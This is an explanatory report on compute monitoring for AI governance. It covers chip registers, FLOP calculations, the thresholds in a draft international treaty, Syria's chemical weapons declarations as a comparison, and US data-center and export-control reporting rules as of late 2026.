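# Compute monitoring for AI governance: keeping data on training infrastructure verified and current

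## What compute monitoring is and what data it needs

Compute monitoring is the practice of keeping a record of the hardware that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and checking that record against the hardware itself. "Compute" is shorthand for computing power. The simplest record is an inventory that lists the number and type of AI chips in a building and the company that owns them. An AI chip is a processor specialized for training or running AI models, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) from Nvidia or a tensor processing unit (TPU) from Google. Governments and researchers want these inventories because many existing and proposed AI rules depend on how much computing power someone has or has used.

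### Why the rules attach to hardware

To make an AI model, a developer needs data, algorithms, computing power and people who know how to combine them. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that computing power is the input a government can most easily control. Data, algorithms and finished models are information, so anyone with a copy can make another, and the original owner may not notice. A chip is a physical object that can be in only one place at a time.

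Large training runs are hard to conceal because they often take thousands of chips in a data center that draws a great deal of power. An owner can lock other people out of a chip, which nobody can do with a published algorithm. Computing power also comes in units that people can count, report and check. Sastry and colleagues describe a supply chain in which a handful of companies dominate chip design, fabrication and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. This concentration may be the most useful property for record-keeping, because a chip's history starts in one of a few known factories, even if it can become unclear later.

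The high price of AI chips also helps monitoring, because large purchases tend to leave invoices and shipping papers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. It puts the cost of 16 Nvidia H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each. At that price, ten thousand chips cost some $300 million, excluding buildings and electricity.

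Proponents of compute monitoring are fairly open about its weaknesses. Rule-makers care about what a model can do, and the amount of computation used to train it is a proxy that MIRI's *Summary* of its work on verification calls useful but imperfect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continues, a result that takes 1,000 chips today will take about 37 in three years, and a record that leaves out small holdings will miss more every year. Some dangerous models, such as those for specialized military applications, already need little computing power, according to Sastry and colleagues. They also warn that monitoring can invade privacy, leak commercial secrets and concentrate power, and they recommend leaving small-scale computing alone.

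These points narrow what a chip record can be used for, but they don't refute the more modest claim that, for the largest training runs, hardware is the input an outsider has the best chance of counting.

### From chips to FLOP

AI chips are rarely used alone. A server is a single computer that usually holds several of them, often eight for the H100. Operators link servers with fast connections into a cluster, whose chips can work on one task as if they were a single machine. Clusters sit in data centers, the buildings that supply power and cooling.

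A cluster's boundaries are harder to define than a building's. Sastry and colleagues use "cluster" for any amount of computing power that can be viewed as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. Scher and colleagues need a definition that can be applied legally, so their draft agreement groups chips together if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work jointly on a task. The agreement covers any such group with more capacity than 16 H100s. Two servers with eight H100s each are therefore just within the limit, and a third in the same building would exceed it.

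Chips differ in speed, so adding them up requires a common unit. The H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, which Scher and colleagues set at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. US export controls use a related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is the rate of operations, in trillions per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. The H100's TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824, so dividing another chip's TPP by 15,824 gives its capacity in H100-equivalents. The unit doesn't account for a chip's memory, which also matters for training, though Scher and colleagues judge that it matters less than speed.

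Two abbreviations that differ by one letter cause a lot of confusion here. FLOP, for floating-point operations, is an amount: the number of arithmetic steps that a training run takes in total. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of steps that hardware performs each second. One multiplication connects them:

training FLOP = number of chips × effective FLOP/s per chip × seconds

The calculation has to use the effective rate because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. Scher and colleagues assume that chips reach 50 percent of their top speed and that the developer trains with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. These two effects cancel out, leaving about 10^15 FLOP/s per chip. Sixteen chips therefore perform about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s and need about 625,000 seconds, a little over a week, to reach 10^22 FLOP. With the exact figure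 of 989 trillion FLOP/s per chip, the time is 7.3 days.

The draft treaty would place training runs above 10^22 FLOP under monitoring and ban those above 10^24 FLOP. Someone misusing a group of 16 chips could cross the lower threshold in a week but would need two years to cross the upper one. This is part of the reason Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips as the largest group that may stay outside monitored facilities.

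The formula also gives the number of chips or the time needed to reach a given amount of compute. To reach 10^24 FLOP in 30 days at the same effective rate, a developer needs about 390 H100s. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues list at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, would take 1,000 H100s around 47 days. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses "large-scale" only for the use of thousands of AI chips over several months. Running 5,000 H100s for 90 days would use nearly 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

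These results are rough because they depend on the number format and on chip utilization. In the first example, a developer who trains with 16-bit numbers at the same 50 percent utilization needs 14.6 days instead of 7.3, and one who uses 8-bit numbers at only 30 percent needs about 12. It seems safest to treat any such conversion as accurate to within a factor of two or three, which is often good enough because the thresholds are a hundredfold apart.

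### Data on infrastructure and data on use

The factors in the formula come from different records. Infrastructure data cover what exists, where it is and who owns it, and they supply the number of chips and their top speed. Use data cover what an operator ran, on which chips and for how long. An inventory alone gives only an upper limit on how much computing a company could have done. It can show that a company with 200 chips could not have finished a certain training run by March, but not that a company with 20,000 chips did.

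Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose locating the chips at some starting point, tracking them from then on, and only afterwards checking what they are being used for. This order is hard to avoid because inspectors cannot check how a chip is used without knowing where it is. They also prefer tracking chips to tracking buildings. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, so several modest data centers can replace one large one, and a secret data center may be hard to spot from outside. Chips come through a supply chain narrow enough to monitor.

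*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies collect use data by logging every job they run. Each entry would record the kind of work, the user, the chip type, the hours of chip time, the model and the data involved. The company would publish the totals by category. In the proposal's made-up example, 66 percent of all computing goes into research on making models more capable. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not be reliable if companies had strong reasons to cheat, but they think extra auditing could keep the error around 6 percent.

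Both kinds of data are needed for what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, in which an operator shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained to hide a violation. For example, a data center with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If the operator can prove how 7.1 million of them were used, the remaining 100,000 amount to about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, even at the chips' full 8-bit speed, which is too little for a run of 10^24 FLOP. Two months of unexplained chip-hours at that rate would be enough, so the accounts have to carry over from one period to the next. The calculation also depends on the count of 10,000 chips, and if that count is wrong, even a flawless log of their use proves very little.

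Infrastructure data could also be collected much sooner. Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors could start visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras right away if governments let them in. Checking how the chips are used without exposing a company's code and models is harder. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the technical methods for this until much more research is done. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *Verification for International AI Governance*, but they too say it would take a few years of serious effort, with new verification hardware inside data centers and a separate facility that all sides trust.

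### Correct, complete, current

Baker and colleagues divide verification into smaller tasks, including confirming that a party's declarations are true, accounting for the use of every known data center, and making sure that nobody has a hidden one. Applying these tasks to an inventory, and allowing for change over time, means testing whether the record is correct, complete, and current.

Suppose an operator declares 10,000 chips at one site. The record is correct if an inspector finds 10,000 chips of the stated type there. But the inspector could spend a month in that building without learning of another 2,000 chips in a warehouse two hundred miles away. Completeness is the hardest of the tests because the evidence for it has to come from outside the declared site, from factories, sales records, power use, or people willing to talk. A record that is correct and complete on the day of the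 inspection can also be out of date a month later, because owners buy, sell, move and scrap chips all the time. The draft treaty would therefore oblige states to update their registers at least every 90 days. Any of these errors carries over into the formula. If a tenth of the chips are missing from the record, a tenth of the possible computation is missing from the estimate.

How much each test matters depends on who is monitoring. An export-control agency wants to know whether a foreign buyer still has the chips it was allowed to buy, and doesn't need a complete picture of everyone else's. A domestic regulator needs to know which companies in its country can carry out large training runs. It can legally demand reports and sales records, and MIRI notes that companies are usually less inclined to cheat than states are. The parties to an international agreement would need all three tests at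 their strictest. Scher and colleagues expect the two main parties, the United States and China, to each assume that the other is hiding chips. Public researchers have no right to enter buildings or demand documents, so they work from public information. Sastry and colleagues list estimates of this kind among the ways to make AI development more visible.

### The setting in late 2026

No such treaty exists, and Scher and colleagues said in 2025 that the political will for the treaty they proposed was missing. Two events in 2026 brought the subject closer to practical politics, though neither was about counting chips.

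In late July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI may soon automate AI research, and asked the US government to back joint work with other countries on the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the speed of that automated development. The letter (reprinted in full in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*) does not mention verification, inspections or chips, and Fortune (2026) found its wording careful and slightly vague. Pacing rival companies and countries would seem to require some way of checking on them, though the signatories did not say so. Fist, Khan and colleagues make that connection in their reply to the letter, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They list verification technology among seven areas in which the United States should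 prepare, so that governments that distrust each other could still make agreements.

In late September, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Both governments' announcements, printed in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, but neither passage provides for verification. Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a system for incident notices at most. One, Paul Triolo, pointed out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Exchanging chip inventories would require much more trust than exchanging incident notices.

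The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Beforehand, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue aimed to avoid misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up the alert channel, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards, he announced an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither account mentions data on chips. What hardware news there was that week pointed towards rivalry. On November 16, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

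## What the first declaration counts, and by when

Any count of AI chips has to start with a baseline declaration, in which an operator or a state lists the AI chips it holds and where they are. Inspectors later compare that list with what they find. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues probably has the most detailed instructions for making one. Article V would give each state 120 days to find its clusters, bring them into declared facilities and hand over a register. An appendix adds a timetable that starts with the largest clusters. The numbers in both are estimates and do not come from trials, and Scher and colleagues ask readers to treat them "only as guesses".

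### Chips, clusters and buildings

Under the draft, the register lists chips, but the duty to declare them depends on whether their cluster exceeds the limit of 16 H100-equivalents. If a future chip were four times as fast as an H100, a cluster of five would exceed the limit.

A group of chips also counts if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s, even if the chips are slow. Scher and colleagues included the memory test to make it harder to spread a forbidden training run over many small groups, presumably because a group with more memory can hold a larger model.

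It is less clear which processors should count. Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so their definition can include hardware built for another purpose that could be adapted for AI. If an ordinary graphics card had a fifth of an H100's capacity, an animation studio with 81 of these cards in one office would have to declare them. A narrower definition would exempt the studio, but it would also let evaders avoid declaration by buying the excluded cards.

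Grouping chips by location also causes problems, because the definition doesn't require the servers in a building to have the same owner or be connected to each other. In a colocation building, one company runs the building and others own the computers inside it. Three small firms there with one eight-chip server each could form a covered cluster without knowing of each other, and only the building's operator would be in a position to notice.

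### Where to set the line

The limit of 16 chips depends partly on the ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a threshold that 16 H100s would take two years to reach. If better algorithms led states to lower the threshold to 10^23 FLOP, the same chips would reach it in 73 days, and states would have to set the limit below two chips to keep the two-year margin.

Nobody could enforce a limit like that. Scher and colleagues think data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and below 100 they expect the search to be quite difficult. By their own account, a threshold of 16 is therefore already hard to enforce, although they would let the treaty's technical body lower it, for example to 8. They also wanted a threshold that hobbyists wouldn't cross by accident, and few individuals can afford 16 H100s. That argument depends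 on 2025 prices and will weaken if companies sell off their old H100s cheaply.

A lower threshold also increases the number of sites, by an amount that depends on how chips are distributed across clusters. Scher and colleagues assume a Pareto distribution, in which a few very large clusters hold much of the total and the number of clusters above a given size falls as a fixed power of that size. If the exponent is 0.8, for instance, there are about six times as many clusters above 1,000 chips as above 10,000.

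In a country where cluster sizes followed this pattern, from 16 H100-equivalents up to a million, a government that required declarations only for clusters above 1,000 would receive about 4 percent as many as with a threshold of 16, and would still count 84 percent of the capacity. The higher threshold would be good enough for a census of the industry, but it would not support a ban at 10^24 FLOP, because a single undeclared cluster of just under 1,000 H100s could finish a run of that size in about 12 days.

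To reduce the number of extra sites, the draft bars states from keeping chips in more places than inspectors can monitor and requires them to merge sites on request. One suggested standard is that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would generally have to move into larger facilities, and their owners would use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider this too onerous, since cloud customers already work remotely, but it might be for a university laboratory that keeps 24 chips on site.

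### When one training run uses several buildings

Suppose a law requires companies to declare every building with more than 5,000 H100s. A company has five buildings with 4,000 each, so it declares nothing. At an effective 10^15 FLOP/s each, its 20,000 chips could together perform 10^24 FLOP in about 14 hours. Chips training one model have to keep exchanging updates to it, and long-distance links slow this down. But even if the links cut the training speed by nine-tenths, the run would take only about six days.

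Distributed training of this kind makes the building a poor unit to count. Scher and Thiergart expect that developers who are free to choose will mostly keep their large runs in a few large data centers. They think that once an agreement bans such runs, a state that wants to cheat will probably do so covertly, for instance by spreading the work widely. They give 5,000 chips as an example of a small-to-medium holding that could contribute to a large run, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centers.

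Under the draft treaty, the five buildings form one cluster if the links between their servers are fast enough or if their chips work jointly on a task. An inspector can check the links by looking at cables and switches. Joint work is harder to check, because a hardware count doesn't show how the chips are used. An operator could also truthfully declare five separate groups in March and connect them in April. The draft forbids states from breaking up clusters or rotating chips among sites to escape monitoring, but a single count wouldn't reveal that either.

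The low threshold solves much of this problem. With a threshold of 16 chips, the register lists all five buildings whether or not anyone has connected them, and monitors can work out what the buildings could do together. The threshold would still miss a network of groups that are each too small to declare. For example, 63 offices with 16 H100s each would hold 1,008 in total. Their ordinary internet connections would be slower than the 25 gigabits per second in the draft's definition, which would make joint training inefficient, though perhaps not impossible.

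Scher and Thiergart favor a physical remedy, in which inspectors would limit how much data can enter and leave a group of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but a very slow outside connection, sufficient to send text answers to users but not to exchange training updates. Groups with such a limit could not easily combine, so it would be meaningful to count each group separately. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology, but inspectors would first need physical access to the chips, and the register would have to list their locations.

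### What the register lists, and how to avoid counting twice

The draft's register lists the chips' location, type and quantity, their serial numbers or other unique identifiers "where available", and the connections between chips. Type and quantity give the capacity, while the connections help show which racks belong to one cluster. A serial number lets an official recognize the same chip in two reports.

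The list does not include the owner's name, or whether a chip is installed, in storage or broken. The list is only a minimum, so negotiators could add these. Article V counts broken chips as working until officials certify their destruction. Without this rule, an owner could write off a thousand chips as defective and repair them later.

Every person or organization with a covered cluster would report it to the national authorities. Each government would then give its register to the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that runs the treaty's inspections. To encourage owners to come forward, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy chips outright, including broken ones at a reduced price, and offer cheap electricity to owners who move their chips into monitored facilities.

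Adding up these reports is difficult. Suppose a colocation building holds 6,000 H100s, 4,000 belonging to tenant A and 2,000 to tenant B. Tenant A also has 400 spare chips in a warehouse across town, and tenant B has ordered another 1,000 that are still with the supplier. The landlord and both tenants receive the same form, and each fills it in honestly.

| Who reports | Chips reported | Chips actually held |
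|---|---|---|
| Landlord | 6,000 | 0 (all belong to the tenants) |
| Tenant A | 4,000 | 4,400, including 400 in storage |
| Tenant B | 3,000 | 2,000, with 1,000 more on order |
| Total | 13,000 | 6,400 |

The total is more than twice the true number, mostly because the landlord and the tenants have reported the same 6,000 chips. If an official notices this and drops the landlord's report, the total falls to 7,000. That is only 600 too high because two errors partly cancel. The total includes 1,000 chips that have not arrived and omits 400 that tenant A did not report because they were not running.

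Serial numbers would fix part of this. An official could use them to merge the three lists and delete the repeats, and tenant B probably couldn't give serial numbers for chips it had not yet received. They wouldn't reveal the 400 spares, which are on nobody's list. The draft counts chips in boxes, since its definition of a cluster doesn't require the chips to be switched on, but the form has to tell owners this. Omitting the spares is also the most serious of the three errors, because 400 H100s, once installed, can perform 10^24 FLOP in 29 days.

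Reporting too many chips also causes problems. If inspectors later find 1,000 fewer chips in the building than the register lists, they can't easily tell whether tenant B made a clerical mistake or moved 1,000 chips elsewhere.

The draft's consolidation rule could also cause counting errors, because small clusters would be moving into larger facilities during the count. The old and new sites might both report the same server, or each might leave it to the other. A population census avoids this by asking where everyone was on one particular night, and a chip count could likewise use a reference date.

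### A deadline for each size

In the appendix to the draft, the authorities start with the largest clusters and work downwards. The first three columns of the table below come from Scher and colleagues. The last two are for the imaginary country described earlier. They show the share of all capacity in covered clusters that the authorities would have reached at each stage, with Pareto exponents of 0.8 and 1.2 respectively.

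| Clusters above (H100-equivalents) | Located and monitored by | Time a cluster of this size needs for 10^24 FLOP | Capacity reached, exponent 0.8 | Capacity reached, exponent 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | day 1 | 1.2 days | 68% | 19% |
| 1,000 | day 10 | 11.7 days | 84% | 37% |
| 100 | day 100 | 117 days | 95% | 66% |
| 16 | year 2 | 731 days | 100% | 100% |

The deadlines closely match the time a cluster of each size would need for a forbidden run. If a cluster of 100 H100s started such a run no earlier than the start of the treaty, it could not finish before about day 117, so monitoring it from day 100 is just soon enough. Scher and colleagues give a similar explanation for the order, adding that large clusters can reach the thresholds fastest and are also the easiest to find because of their size, power use and staff.

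They claim that the authorities would register most chips quickly, even though most clusters would take much longer. They base this on a Pareto curve they fitted to Pilz and colleagues' data on AI supercomputers. The direction is plausible, since fewer than 1 percent of clusters hold two-thirds of the capacity in the imaginary country with an exponent of 0.8. But the speed depends heavily on the exponent, as the last two columns show. The supercomputer data also probably contain little about clusters of 20 or 50 chips, so the lower end of the curve is an extrapolation. The true share on the first day could be well above or below either figure.

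Day 1 is more feasible than it sounds because states would already be tracking clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents, training staff and setting up facilities to receive chips before the treaty takes effect. Even so, Scher and colleagues allow "days or weeks" for locating large data centers in their notes on Article V. They also mention a slower schedule, with ten days for clusters above 100,000 and another 30 for those above 10,000. They acknowledge that any staged schedule gives states more opportunity to hide chips. An owner with 900 chips could use the first hundred days to split them into 60 groups of 15, each too small to declare, which would break the treaty but might go unnoticed.

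The two-year stage is hard to reconcile with Article V, which requires each state to locate and register every covered cluster within 120 days. One possible reading is that the 120 days are for registering reported clusters, and the rest of the two years would be for finding small clusters whose owners had not reported them. Under the appendix, all covered clusters should have been reported to the national authorities by day 100, which leaves time to compile the register. On a literal reading, however, a government that discovers a 40-chip cluster in month 14 is in breach of Article V even though it is on schedule under the appendix.

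### Syria's first declaration

Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons shows how long a first list can stay unfinished. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans them, in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention's inspections, helped it prepare the declaration. Syria sent provisional information on 19 September and 2 October and the initial declaration on 23 October, according to the OPCW (2023). This was much faster than the 120 days in the AI draft.

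Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. Other countries destroyed the declared chemicals that left Syria in 2014, and inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. Disarmament therefore looked complete when measured only against Syria's declaration.

Meanwhile, OPCW specialists were questioning the list itself. The OPCW (2021) counted 24 rounds of consultations and 17 amendments to Syria's declaration by March 2021. The work had revealed another production facility, four research and development facilities, five chemical warfare agents and several thousand large-calibre munitions. Bashar al-Assad's government had made 20 amendments by the time it fell in December 2024, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria's chemical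 weapons stockpile* (2025). Its successor submitted three more in June 2026, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. That would bring the total to 23, though this figure combines two press reports and is not an OPCW count.

The number of unresolved issues with Syria's chemical weapons declaration barely fell between 2022 and 2026. In January 2022, 20 of 24 issues were unresolved, according to Global Issues' *UN disarmament chief urges Syria to come clean on chemical weapons* (2022). By May 2026, inspectors had raised 26 issues in total and resolved seven, leaving 19. The OPCW still did not accept the declaration as accurate and complete, according to its monthly report for that May, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW had information that more than 100 others may have been involved. Its inspectors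 had just found dozens of bombs and rockets at several undeclared sites.

Syria's new government added some of the finds to its declaration, and in August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. The OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, called this important progress on 24 November, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). According to Defence24, 19 issues were still open after the August operation.

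The comparison with AI chips has limits. Assad's government was hiding weapons, whereas many errors in a chip register would be honest mistakes, like those in the colocation building. Sales and factory records for chips also exist outside the country that owns the chips, which should make gaps easier to find.

But Syria's experience since Assad's fall is relevant to honest states too. The new government has let inspectors in and handed over more than 100,000 documents, yet it still can't say how large the program was. Its foreign minister told reporters that land mines, damaged sites and destroyed records were making this hard to establish, according to Arab News. A government that wants to declare every AI chip in its territory may likewise not know where they all are. If it finds a 40-chip cluster in month 14, it will need a way to add it to the declaration without being treated as a cheat,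 and Article V doesn't provide one.

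## What governments now require data centers to report

Governments already require some reports about data centers, though not for a treaty, and only some of these reports count AI chips. Export-control officials want to know who ends up using American chips, and energy officials want to know how much electricity and water a data center uses.

| Scheme | Who reports | What, and how often | Who receives it | Does it count AI chips? |
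|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023 to January 2025) | Developers of the largest models, owners of the largest clusters | Training plans and test results, location and capacity of clusters; quarterly under a proposal that never became final | Commerce Department | Only as total capacity |
| US remote access rule, monthly reports | Exporters that supply US-headquartered users in five countries | Product, quantity, capacity and parties; monthly | Commerce Department | Yes, by shipment |
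| US remote access rule, customer checks | Data centers outside the United States | Who owns their customers; when they buy chips | The chip supplier, which must be able to show it to the Commerce Department | Only capacity that certain customers use |
| Malaysia's planned law | Data centers | GPU imports, power use, operators, locations; not yet in force | Trade ministry | Yes, if the chips are under US export control |
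| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | Data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment | Energy, water, waste heat and similar figures; yearly | National governments and the European Commission | No |
| US building energy survey | A sample of commercial buildings | Energy use and building features; every few years | Energy Information Administration | No |
| China's computing statistics | Data center operators | Racks and computing capacity; the ministry publishes national totals | Industry ministry | Only as total capacity |

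### The American reports that ended in 2025

The United States came closest to a national register of clusters under Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to report any training run above 10^26 operations, along with their plans, security measures and safety test results. Companies also had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster that could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations per second.

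Both thresholds were very high. At the H100's 16-bit speed, a cluster needed about 101,000 chips to qualify, more than 6,000 times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. But the order didn't specify a number format, and at the 8-bit speed about 50,500 chips would have been enough. Whether a company with 70,000 H100s had to report them therefore depended on which format was used. The definition also covered only machines in a single data center. And because the duties to report training runs and clusters were separate, a company with 10,000 H100s could have had to report a four-month training run but not the chips it ran on.

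The Commerce Department first surveyed companies in early 2024 under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. That September it proposed making the reports quarterly. Companies would have had to tell the department about any covered training run or cluster, including those planned for the next six months, and then answer its questions within 30 days. The department expected the rule to cover no more than about 15 companies. It did not publish the survey answers or the share of companies that responded.

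President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the department had turned its proposal into a final rule.

Two other schemes came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let foreign data centers that passed a review receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system, extended the idea to companies with data centers in many countries. BIS required these companies to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries. A company from a close US partner could put no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power, measured in TPP, outside the partner countries.

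Checking a limit like that requires a worldwide total for the company. Companies in the program would have needed their own up-to-date inventory, which is arguably closer to the draft treaty's register than anything in the 2023 order. But BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and it abolished both schemes in November 2026.

### The 12-million-TPP trigger

The rule that abolished them, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", is now the main American source of data on chips abroad. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS still collects comments. It took effect on November 19, 2026, and the comment period runs until January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting computing power in third countries.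 Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore.

A supplier now needs a license if it knows its chips are going to a data center outside the United States that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to certain foreign companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

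Twelve million TPP amounts to 758 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). With Nvidia's newer B200 chips, it takes only 334, or five 72-chip racks. The Diffusion Rule would have let each customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, more than twice as much.

At an effective rate of 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, 758 H100s need about 15 days to perform 10^24 FLOP. They could match the computation behind DeepSeek-R1 in two months. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough capacity for a substantial training run without anyone needing a license, though those chips would take more than four years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

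The trigger counts only the computing power a customer can access. Suppose a data center in Spain has 10,000 H100s and rents 700 of them to a Chinese company. Those 700 chips total about 11.1 million TPP, so no license is required, and nobody has a reason under the rule to count the other 9,300.

It is less clear how the limit applies when several Chinese companies rent from the same data center. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes adding up the access of all covered companies. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the trigger in terms of a single company and advises operators to keep a total for each customer group. If ten unrelated Chinese startups rented 100 H100s each, the data center would be over the limit on the first reading and far below it on the second. Most other law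 firms also write of "companies" in the plural, which favors the first reading.

### Linked data centers

The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers", so an operator cannot avoid the trigger by spreading a customer over several connected sites. Morrison Foerster defines linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Sites count as linked even if their only connection is digital. Three linked sites that each rent 300 H100s to the same Chinese company together provide about 14.2 million TPP, which exceeds the trigger.

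This definition suits distributed training better than the one in the 2023 order, which covered one building at a time. It still leaves a gap, because it depends on how data centers are connected and not on how many of them a customer uses. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of three unrelated operators, for a total of 2,100. It is unclear whether the data centers would count as "linked" if the company's own software coordinated the three groups over the internet. Each operator would also see only its own 700 chips. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up capacity to be central issues in the public comments.

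### What suppliers have to find out about customers

The seller of the chips does most of the checking. It must obtain information about how the data center screens its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. BIS can ask to see this information. If the data center refuses or cannot supply enough of it, the law presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead.

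The inquiry extends to the tenants' own customers. A Singaporean company might rent 800 H100s in Spain to train a model for a customer in Beijing. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that this counts as access "for" the Chinese company if the exporter has reason to know of it. The seller would have to look past the data center and the Singaporean company to learn about the customer in Beijing, and nobody in the chain has much commercial interest in asking.

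None of this produces a regular report to the government. The information may stay in the seller's files until BIS requests it or someone applies for a license. Those files could be very useful to an investigator looking into a particular data center, but they would be much less useful for counting the H100s in Spain on a given day, because they describe customers at the time of a sale and cover only data centers that have bought controlled hardware since the rule began.

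The operator has duties of its own after the sale. If a data center rents 500 H100s to Chinese companies in March and another 300 in June, the computing power it rents to them rises from 7.9 million to 12.7 million TPP. The rule treats this increase as a transfer that needs authorization, even though no chips have moved. According to WilmerHale, the duty applies to anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, including an operator that had no part in importing it. Sellers that ship without a license must warn recipients of this duty.

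Compute for "commercial recommender systems", such as software that suggests products in an online shop, is exempt if the supplier files information with BIS. According to Katten, the required details include the customer, the amount of TPP and the checks performed. Katten also notes that the rule's introduction seems to contradict the exemption, since it lets operators serving such systems continue for only 90 days before they need a license.

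### The 90-day transition

Data centers that already provided a "significant" amount of computing power to covered companies before publication have 90 days to obtain a license if they want to continue. Counted from November 19, the deadline is February 17, 2027. Data centers that miss it may face restrictions on future chip purchases.

This is a sharp change from May, when BIS (2026) issued guidance that did not require bona fide data center operators to stop using chips they already had. The license applications could also give BIS its first systematic list of foreign data centers that rent large amounts of American computing power to Chinese companies, so they would work a little like a baseline declaration.

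The list will probably be incomplete. The rule doesn't define "significant", although A&O Shearman (*BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026) considers it reasonable to expect the word to mean at least 12 million TPP. WilmerHale notes that the rule also doesn't identify the prohibition these licenses would provide relief from. An operator that believes it is below the threshold, or doubts that the threshold applies to it, may not apply for a license.

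Some operators also have a reason to avoid disclosure. BIS now maintains that a 2023 restriction already required a license when a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data center's computing capacity, and it encourages companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. If an operator's largest tenant has been a Chinese company since 2024, applying for a license to continue the arrangement would therefore disclose what BIS may regard as a past violation.

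The rule's legal basis is also open to challenge. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its export regulations, and it supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have extended its authority but which Congress has not passed. WilmerHale concludes that it is unclear whether BIS has the power to impose every part of the new rule. If a court struck down the service provisions, the controls on physical shipments could survive, but much of the new information about who uses the chips would be lost.

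### Monthly reports on shipments to five countries

The part of the rule closest to a chip count applies to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on to others. Shipments to these countries now need a license, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and BIS receives monthly reports.

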